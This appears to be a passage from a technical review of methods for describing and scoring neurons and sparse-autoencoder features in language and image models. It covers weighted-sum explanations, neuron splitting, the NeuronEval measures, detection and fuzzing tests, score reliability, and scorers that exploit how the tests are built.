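Revision raised the simulation score in every layer, by about 0.05 to 0.10. This compares NeuronScope with its own first drafts, so it shows that revision helps, but not that several descriptions are better than one. Revision also selects from up to 40 candidates by their simulation score, so we would expect some increase. If the final scores come from the same held-out texts used for selection, they are too high.

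The number of descriptions is not a reliable count of concepts either. The team studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical. The count also depends on how GPT-4o words its drafts. One Llama neuron had six final descriptions, all about code. Three concern "#" symbols or the start of a comment, and two concern faulty or unfinished code. One original draft was about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but no final description mentions calculation. The method can therefore split one concept into several descriptions and omit another.

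One of the six descriptions also mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets. In the drafts for another neuron, double curly brackets surround the active tokens, so they seem to be the prompt's highlighting marks. GPT-4o probably treated them as part of the text.

An appendix compares NeuronScope's descriptions of five Llama neurons with descriptions made by the method of Choi and colleagues, but it gives no scores. Some examples suggest that more descriptions do not always mean more concepts. For one neuron, the older method described the names of US cities in contexts such as universities, including Rolla and Corvallis. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of the same idea, and they imply different responses to a town with no notable institution. For another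 neuron, one description covers only the word "combo" when it refers to combining two particular video-game items, which is probably a detail from one or two excerpts.

### Scoring a set of descriptions

NeuronScope aims to find the description that best predicts activations on the texts belonging to one concept. This does not test whether a reader can tell which description applies to a new text. Suppose a neuron responds only to snow and dogs, and its two descriptions are "snow" and "animals". Each description may predict the activations well on the texts for its own concept, but a reader with both descriptions would wrongly expect the neuron to be active on a new text about cats.

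The set could instead be scored as a whole, with a simulator reading all the descriptions and making one prediction for each token, on texts that include every concept as well as unrelated ones. In the earlier example of a neuron for snow and dogs, the two descriptions average 0.65 when scored separately but score 0.99 together. Averaging separate scores can therefore make a good set look poor. Scoring within each concept can also hide descriptions that are too broad.

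### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum

A single explanation can also cover several concepts if it gives each one a weight. In their 2024 method, Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng predict the activation of an image neuron as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c. For the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs, the explanation includes 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The method fits the weights to the whole range of activations, so it can find the dogs too.

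The probabilities come either from labelled data or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. First, a regression that pushes most weights to zero finds promising concepts. The method then builds the explanation by repeatedly trying the ten unused concepts with the largest weights and adding the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would add too little. This takes about four seconds per neuron.

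For testing, a different SigLIP model simulates each neuron from its explanation on images that the method did not use for fitting. Oikarinen and Weng use all of these test images, 10,000 for ImageNet, so the score does not favour strong activations. The average correlations between simulated and real activations were:

| Network | Best earlier method | Weighted sum, labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
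|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, gives each neuron a single label, so some of the gain comes from using more concepts. The SigLIP version could also have an advantage because its explainer and simulator are similar models. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a simulator from another model family, and the SigLIP version still did best.

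Even these explanations leave most of the activation unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng put the simulated activations into ResNet-50 and measured how much its loss changed on each image. The score is 0 if the simulated activations change the loss as much as the neuron's average activation would, and 1 if they don't change it at all. The SigLIP version scored 0.073 and the best earlier method 0.022.

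A weighted sum also has trouble when concepts matter only in combination. For example, a neuron might respond to white cats and black dogs, but not to black cats or white dogs. With weights for cat, dog, white and black, the predictions for a white cat and a black dog add up to the same total as those for a black cat and a white dog, so no choice of weights can make the first two high and the last two low. The explanation would need "white cat" and "black dog" as separate concepts. As with OR, you also can't tell from a list of weighted concepts whether they are unrelated or examples of one broader concept.

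### Splitting the neuron itself

If different concepts activate a neuron through different inputs, one can split the neuron by input. *DUNE* does this for image models. It takes the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then clusters the regions by these contributions. Two regions fall into the same cluster if the same earlier units activated the neuron, whether or not the regions look alike.

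Each cluster becomes a subunit with part of the neuron's original weights. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + 3b + c, where a is active on dogs, b on oceans and c on both. The dog subunit gets 2a + 0.5c and the ocean subunit gets 3b + 0.5c. For a picture of a dog with a = 4, b = 0 and c = 2, the dog subunit outputs 9 and the ocean subunit outputs 1. Their sum is 10, the same as the original neuron's value. The rest of the network receives the same number as before, so the network's output does not change.

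In tests on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, DUNE's subunits scored 65 on the similarity of the inputs that most activate each unit, compared with 36 for the original neurons and 57 for the best sparse autoencoder. On a second score, for how well one concept predicts a unit's activation over the full range, the subunits reached 34, compared with 10 for the original neurons and 33 for the best sparse autoencoder. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from the five best sparse autoencoders lowered classification accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points, while DUNE did not lower it.

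DUNE has other drawbacks. It splits each neuron separately, so a hundred neurons that respond to dogs can produce a hundred dog subunits. Unlike sparse-autoencoder features, the subunits are rarely zero and can be negative, which makes it harder to say when a subunit's concept is present. In the example, the ocean subunit is slightly active on a dog.

### Searching for a direction that is easy to describe

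Combining neurons can also isolate a concept. If one neuron responds equally to snow and dogs and another responds only to dogs, the first activation minus the second responds only to snow. This combination is a direction in the layer's activation space. In 2023, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that are easy to describe. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

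1. Describe the direction and simulate its activations in the same way as for a neuron.
2. Hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction so that its real activations correlate with them more closely.

The second step is possible because the correlation changes smoothly with the direction, so one can calculate which small adjustment would raise it fastest. The new direction may then fit a different description better, so one repeats the first step.

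With top-and-random sampling, the directions in layer 10 had an average simulation score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. A score of 0.718 is higher than about 98.5% of the neurons' scores.

The comparison shows that directions with accurate short descriptions exist, even in a layer whose neurons score badly, but not that these directions are better units for understanding the model. The search adjusts a direction to raise its score, whereas the neurons are scored unchanged. A direction has hundreds or thousands of numbers to adjust, so the search can probably find a matching direction for many different descriptions, including some for concepts that the model never uses. The search also finds one direction at a time, so it does not explain everything in a layer, and a polysemantic neuron's behaviour may still be unexplained after many searches.

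### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder avoids the last problem by learning directions for the whole layer together. Its training doesn't use descriptions, so a good description score is better evidence for one of its directions than for a direction that someone optimised for that score.

Training an autoencoder is useful only if its features differ from the model's neurons. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* measured the correlation between features of Claude 3 Sonnet and every neuron in the preceding layers. For a random set of features, even the best-matching neuron had almost nothing in common with the feature. A sample of 100 random features was also significantly more interpretable, on average, than 100 random neurons.

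The result is different for transcoders, which learn to imitate a feed-forward block using a larger set of sparsely active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Most of the differences between transcoders trained from different random starting points come from the features that do not match a neuron. A transcoder replaces the block that contains the neurons, so its features may be more likely to match them than those of the autoencoder for Claude were.

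Results differ on whether neurons or learned features are easier to describe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that learned features score higher than neurons on standard tests, and that transcoder features score highest. In the tests of PRISM, descriptions of neurons scored higher than descriptions of features, although the models differed and the treatment of ties may have lowered the scores for features.

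*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers do not know how much sparse autoencoders improve on neurons, because recent work on tracing a model's computations has rarely used neurons as a baseline. The paper recommends first explaining as much as possible with neurons. It also calls for better ways to group neurons and give each group a single description.

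### Features that account for most of the activation

Most evaluations count every feature equally, although some features are active far more often and more strongly than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, published in October, asked whether the features that account for most of the activation are as interpretable as the rest. They define the dominance of feature i on an input as

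|fᵢ| / (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

where each f is the strength of one feature. If three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging over inputs gives each feature's overall dominance. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, out of dictionaries with thousands of features.

Their evaluation, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), divides the features into four groups by dominance and samples from each. A language model writes a description of each sampled feature in the usual way. DAME then divides the inputs into three levels, according to whether the feature's activation is low, medium or high. A judge model receives the description and one input from each level, and ranks the three inputs by activation. The score is the share of rankings that are completely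 correct. Random guessing would score 1/6, or about 17%.

Every question includes a strong activation and a weak one, so a rare concept cannot produce a perfect score just because the test inputs never activate the feature. The ranking also tests whether a description captures how strongly a feature activates, not only whether it is active. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and compared the correct description of each with one that confused its medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. Predicting activations on a fixed numerical scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

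Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders. The judge ranked the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small, but the dominant features scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders. It was largest for designs that keep a fixed number of features active, at about 5 to 6 percentage points for two of them. Two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suggest that the settings used for these two designs left too many features active at once. When they controlled the number of active features directly, on artificial data, JumpReLU had the largest gap of any design.

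The gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared features that were active equally often, and changed the explainer and the judge. A single concept can also be hard to describe, so a low ranking score does not prove that a feature is polysemantic. They therefore trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, where no judge was needed. The activations of dominant features were less likely to fall within a single concept on this data too.

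Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a feature's share of the activation. A feature could be strongly active and have little effect on the output, or the reverse. Most of the models were small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters. The gap in ranking scores also appeared in autoencoders for larger models, up to Qwen3-32B, but those tests covered fewer models and layers.

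Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Redundant features can respond to different inputs. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens in the sample, with only seven in common, so accurate descriptions of their inputs would suggest that they represent different concepts. But their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations usually made "aim" more likely in the same set of prompts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, meaning that the autoencoder divides one direction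 among several features that are active in different contexts.

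## Choosing a score that penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Researchers usually score formulas with IoU, and text descriptions with a simulation score, an AUC or the neuron's activation on newly written text. These scores are not comparable, and some barely fall when a description is badly wrong. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures from this literature and from standard statistics into one framework, NeuronEval, and tested which can be trusted.

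NeuronEval treats every evaluation as a comparison of two lists of numbers. One list holds the neuron's activation on each input, which can be an image, a pixel or a token. The other scores how well the description fits each input, usually from 0 to 1. These scores can come from labelled data, human raters, a model such as a simulator, or new inputs written to fit the description. In a common type of human study, people view the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether a label fits them. In this framework, such a study measures only recall, because it uses only inputs that activate the neuron.

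A formula also produces a list of this kind. If a model supplies a probability for each concept, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities for AND, uses 1 − p for NOT, and uses 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR. Take an image with a probability of 0.6 for water, 0.5 for river and 0.2 for blue. "Water OR river" then has a probability of 0.8, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These rules assume that the concepts are independent, which water and river are not, but they allow formulas and text descriptions to be scored in the same way.

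### Why rare concepts cause trouble

The neuron for pets described earlier is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. With only these six pictures, most measures other than precision and recall would distinguish the labels "dog", "pet" and "animal". Real concepts appear in a much smaller share of pictures, so suppose the dataset also contains 9,994 landscapes with no animals, and the neuron is inactive on all of them.

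Four more measures need defining:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall.
- AUC is the probability that the description fits a random active input better than a random silent one, with ties counting as half. Inverse AUC, which is close to the measure used for PRISM, swaps the roles: it is the probability that an input that fits the description activates the neuron more than one that doesn't.
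- Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the description, minus its average on the rest.

| Measure | dog | pet | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 1 | 0.9998 |
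| Inverse AUC | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.50 |

Three of the six pictures that the label "animal" covers are wrong, so precision and IoU fall to 0.5. But those three are only 0.03% of the pictures on which the neuron is silent, so AUC hardly changes. Inverse AUC and mean activation difference instead barely change when a label is too narrow. The cat that "dog" leaves out is one of 9,998 pictures that don't show a dog, so it hardly affects the average.

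Correlation penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. When the neuron's activation and the concept are both binary and rarely equal to 1, correlation is approximately √(precision × recall), so it falls if either precision or recall falls.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Both start with the correct or best available concept for a neuron and change its labels at random. The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

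The tests used real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models, and ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly. The ideal neurons ranged from active on about half of the inputs to active on one in 10,000. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test.

Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. Recall, AUC and correlation with top-and-random sampling penalise broad descriptions too little, while precision, inverse AUC and mean activation difference penalise narrow ones too little. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values, failed both tests because their scores largely depend on inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, and most inputs are of this kind.

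The table shows how much the score of an ideal neuron fell in the extra labels test, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Active on 1 input in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| AUC | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

Top-and-random sampling makes an otherwise passing measure fail. The test used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. If a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, about one silent input in 1,000 also has an extra label, so the 25 random inputs have only a 2.5% chance of including one. The top inputs seldom reveal the mistake either, because about half activate the neuron and the rest are silent inputs, which are just as unlikely to have an extra label.

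Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so the team repeated the tests on an image classifier using WordNet, a database that arranges words into broader and narrower categories. A description that was too broad covered a real category, such as all dogs instead of one breed. The same five measures passed. Some of the others did better than with random labels, but not well enough to pass. AUC, for example, fell for 52% of neurons, up from 17% with random labels.

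Tests that use newly written inputs count those inputs as positive examples and ordinary inputs as negative ones, although some ordinary inputs also contain the concept. A measure that passes the missing labels test would therefore penalise a good description. To avoid this, researchers tend to use inverse AUC or mean activation difference, which don't penalise missing labels but also don't penalise descriptions that are too narrow. One remedy is to measure precision on new inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did.

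The team also tested the measures on neurons with known roles, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation had the best result at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU and F1 at 0.81. Recall had 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling had 0.66. These results support those of the two checks, but hidden neurons may behave differently, especially if they respond to several concepts.

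### A neuron with two concepts

A description that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts is too narrow. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pictures of snow and 100 pictures of dogs, in a dataset of 100,000 pictures. The description "snow" covers half of the active pictures, as in the missing labels test. Its precision is 1, its inverse AUC is 0.9995 and its mean activation difference is 0.999, so by these measures the description looks nearly perfect. But its recall and IoU are 0.5, its F1 is 0.67 and its correlation is 0.71.

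Another description might cover all the snow and dog pictures, plus 200 pictures to which the neuron does not respond. Its IoU, F1 and correlation would match those for "snow" to two decimal places. Precision and recall are worth reporting alongside the overall score because they would show whether each description is too broad or too narrow.

IoU and correlation also have different scales. If a neuron responds to k equally common, rare concepts and the description names only one, IoU is 1/k but correlation is about 1/√k. With five concepts, the same description scores 0.20 on IoU and 0.45 on correlation.

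A measure that passes both checks may still fail to reveal a missing concept. If the neuron were active on 180 pictures of snow and 20 of dogs, "snow" would have an IoU of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.95. The checks remove half of the labels and require the score to fall by only 0.001, so they are a poor test of how severely a measure penalises leaving out a minor concept.

### Detection and fuzzing

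Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests for sparse-autoencoder features that take less compute. The tests also work for neurons. In both, a scorer, usually a language model, gives yes-or-no answers.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text that fits the description and 0 for each that doesn't. In one example, the description is about the tight end position in American football, so the scorer should answer 1 for a text about a Patriots tight end and 0 for a text about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

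In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the description fits every marked token. In the same example, a text about a defensive end has "defensive" and "to the" marked. The correct answer is 0 because "to the" has nothing to do with the description, even though the text is about football.

The table gives the cost of scoring a feature on 100 texts, and of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, at the prices in the paper:

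| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost for 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

The more efficient form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, but the providers of the leading closed models did not offer these. For those models, simulation used almost 30 times as many input tokens as detection.

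Different tests can score the same description very differently. One feature's description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised marked verbs such as "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs also appear in many texts that don't activate the feature. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily tell a marked web address from other marked words, but a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

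Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, therefore agree with people about as well as simulation does, or better. But the raters judged how well a description fitted particular texts, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether it also fits texts that don't activate the feature.

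Detection has the same weakness as AUC when the inactive texts are random. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. For a feature that responds equally to snow and dogs, the description "snow" would misclassify half of the active texts, giving an accuracy of 75%. If the description covered both concepts but wrongly added a third that appears in one inactive text out of 1,000, the 100 inactive texts would contain an average of 0.1 examples of the third concept. The expected accuracy would then be 99.95%.

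The remedy is to choose inactive texts that resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking these texts from features with similar directions. Even then, scores from different projects are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports detection and fuzzing as AUCs instead of accuracies, and attributes most of the variation in such scores to pipeline choices.

### Comparing formulas with text descriptions

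*Beyond Top Activations* compares formulas, single concepts, text descriptions and weighted sums on the same neurons. The neurons come from late layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16. In the first stage, the image-and-text model SigLIP estimated how well each explanation fitted 10,000 test images. The score is the correlation with the neuron's activations on all of them:

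| Method | Form of explanation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One label | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Compositional Explanations | Formula of three labels | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | Five formulas of three labels | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| INVERT | Formula of three class labels | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| MILAN | Text | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Text | 0.15 | 0.10 |
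| MAIA | Text | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | One concept | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear Explanations | One concept | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Linear Explanations | Weighted sum | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Clustered formulas barely improved on ordinary ones, although they contain up to 15 labels. To score them, the team predicted the middle of an activation range wherever that range's formula held, and added up the predictions for all five ranges.

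The comparison puts formulas at a disadvantage. The first three methods use the labels in Broden, which lack many of the animal species that these classifiers recognise. INVERT builds its formulas from the classifier's own classes and broader categories, and did much better on ResNet-50. The Broden methods also need a grid of activations, but each ViT-B-16 neuron in the test had only one activation per image, which was copied to every position. The low scores therefore don't show that AND, OR and NOT are a poor way to describe neurons.

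In the second stage, people rated the five best methods that give a single concept or a text description, but not the formulas and weighted sums with several concepts. The study covered 100 random neurons from each network. For each description, three raters judged each of 180 images. The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw 15 images at a time and selected those that fitted the description.

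Labelling all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 per description. To choose a useful sample, the team standardised each neuron's activations and SigLIP's predictions, so that both measured the distance from their average. They then drew images with the probability

q(x) = 0.8 × g(x) + 0.2 / 50,000

where g(x) is proportional to the size of the product of the two standardised values. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample counts one tenth as much in the score. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, less than the 30 reported in the first version of the study.

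Rating errors are a bigger problem for rare concepts. The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of the 50,000 images and one rater labelled them all, about 38 positive labels would be correct and about 11,500 would be false. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a concept was present, given the ratings. If the initial probability is 5% and two of three raters select an image, the result is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. If all three select it, the result is 66%.

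The initial probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. This choice affects the average correlations considerably:

| Method | ResNet-50, same for every image | ResNet-50, from SigLIP | ViT-B-16, same for every image | ViT-B-16, from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
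| INVERT, one label | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the size of its lead is uncertain. It uses SigLIP to find its explanations, so it may benefit when SigLIP also contributes to the score. Without SigLIP's probabilities, its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B-16 shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008, and the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant in either network. In the smaller first version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues also found that Linear Explanations did best, but the other methods ranked differently on ResNet-50.

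The two methods that use language models to write text, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, did not beat the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because these methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too narrow, and because the descriptions vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. By contrast, Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations. The raters, who were not experts and often disagreed, may also have favoured simple descriptions.

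Even the best scores are usually low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Polysemanticity is probably part of the reason. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well. A few ViT-B-16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

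### Matching the score to the claim

The right score depends on what someone wants to say about the neuron:

| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| The neuron is active whenever the concept is present | Precision |
| The neuron is active only when the concept is present | Recall |
| The description covers what activates the neuron and little else | IoU or F1, reported with precision and recall |
| The description predicts how strongly the neuron responds | Correlation on all inputs or a correctly weighted sample |
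| The description identifies the right kinds of text | Detection, with similar texts that don't activate the neuron |
| The description identifies the right tokens | Fuzzing, with plausible wrong tokens marked |

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that a good measure must pass their two checks, but that passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it depends on a neuron's average activation, which the next layer can cancel out. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons with known concepts, cosine similarity's score for finding the correct pairings fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures' scores did not change. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

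A suitable measure can also give a low score for reasons unrelated to the description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that a sparse-autoencoder feature may fail to activate on inputs that clearly fit its concept, and that a test based on a description can't easily distinguish this from a bad description. The paper instead measures how reliably a feature activates on new texts similar to its known examples, without using a description.

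A description can score highly even if it applies to many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Notes on some of these 101 features mention narrower roles, such as plural nouns in algebra or in scientific texts. A detection test with random inactive texts could give "plural nouns" a high score for all 101 features.

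McCann proposes testing each description against the features most similar to its own. The scorer compares a text that activates only the described feature with one that activates only a similar feature, and decides which fits the description better. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as detection. McCann has not yet tried it with a language model as the scorer. A low score for "plural nouns" would show that the label is too broad to distinguish the feature from similar ones, though the label could still be true, since several features can respond to plural nouns.

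## Checking that a score reflects the description

A score is evidence about a description only if it depends on that description. But the score may also depend on arbitrary settings, such as which texts were randomly sampled. A scorer may also do well by using clues in how the test is built, without reading the description. Two papers from 2026 examined these problems, mostly for sparse-autoencoder features and partly for neurons. Other papers examined whether features of random networks, or features with random parts, can also get high scores.

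### Scores that change with the settings

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) measured how much scores depend on choices that researchers usually treat as unimportant. The team aimed for about 250 sparse-autoencoder features per experiment in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, and also purity, which measures whether a feature's highest activations fall on texts that fit the description. They then varied one setting at a time:

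- the corpus (the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub)
- the random draw of activating texts from one corpus
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, by paraphrasing the description

To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

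The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one setting to the next. An ICC of 1 means that each feature's score stays the same across settings, while an ICC of 0 means that a feature's score in one setting doesn't help predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The team treats values under 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

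Suppose we score three features on one draw of texts and then on a second draw:

| Feature | First draw | Second draw, reliable score | Second draw, unreliable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ICC | | 0.92 | −0.03 |

The average on the second draw is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that the unreliable score has reordered the features.

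The team's results were as follows, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second in each cell:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

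For simulation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) across random draws was close to zero in both models. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's architecture accounted for less than 7%. This matters because researchers often use such scores to compare architectures. The percentages are approximate because the team did not test every combination of settings.

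Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on simulation and detection scores, as it should. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even under paraphrasing, so they partly depend on how a description is worded.

The choice of draw also affects which features score highest. Of 250 features, the ten with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped between draws about as little as two random sets of ten, which would share 0.4 features on average. Someone who picks the ten best-described features for closer study would therefore get a mostly different set from another draw. Comparing the descriptions would not reveal this, because they stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

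A score with a low ICC can still be reliable for some uses. The ICC can be low because the descriptions fit their features about equally well, so even a little noise changes the features' order. Noise in individual scores also tends to cancel out in an average over many features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same automated test five times on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with a different random seed each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin calculates that two single-run averages have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable.

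Average scores can therefore distinguish sets of features that differ substantially, but they may not distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and differences between runs of the same variant obscured any difference between the variants.

### When a new corpus should change the score

Testing a description on a different corpus can reveal something real about the unit, unlike drawing a new sample from the same corpus. A description of a Python-code feature may be accurate on GitHub even though the feature is almost never active on Wikipedia. If the description of a polysemantic unit omits a concept because the first corpus had few or no examples of it, the score should fall on the second corpus and expose the omission.

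*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues that specialised features cannot explain all of the instability, because scores disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which the paper treats as similar web text. This argument is not conclusive, because the Pile contains more code and scientific papers than C4, so some of the disagreement could still be real.

It is more informative to compare the effect of a new corpus with the effect of a new draw from the same corpus. On Pythia-160M, only the fuzzing score was clearly less consistent across corpora (0.08) than across draws from one corpus (0.35). The other three scores had poor consistency in both cases, so sampling noise could explain much of their disagreement between corpora.

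### Getting a high score by counting marks

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested simple rules that use only features of how the test was built, such as the positions of the marked tokens or the order of the texts. The rules use neither the description nor the words of the text.

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit a description. Neuronpedia's code marks the tokens differently depending on whether the text activates the feature:

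- In an activating text, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that text.
- In an inactive text, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up.

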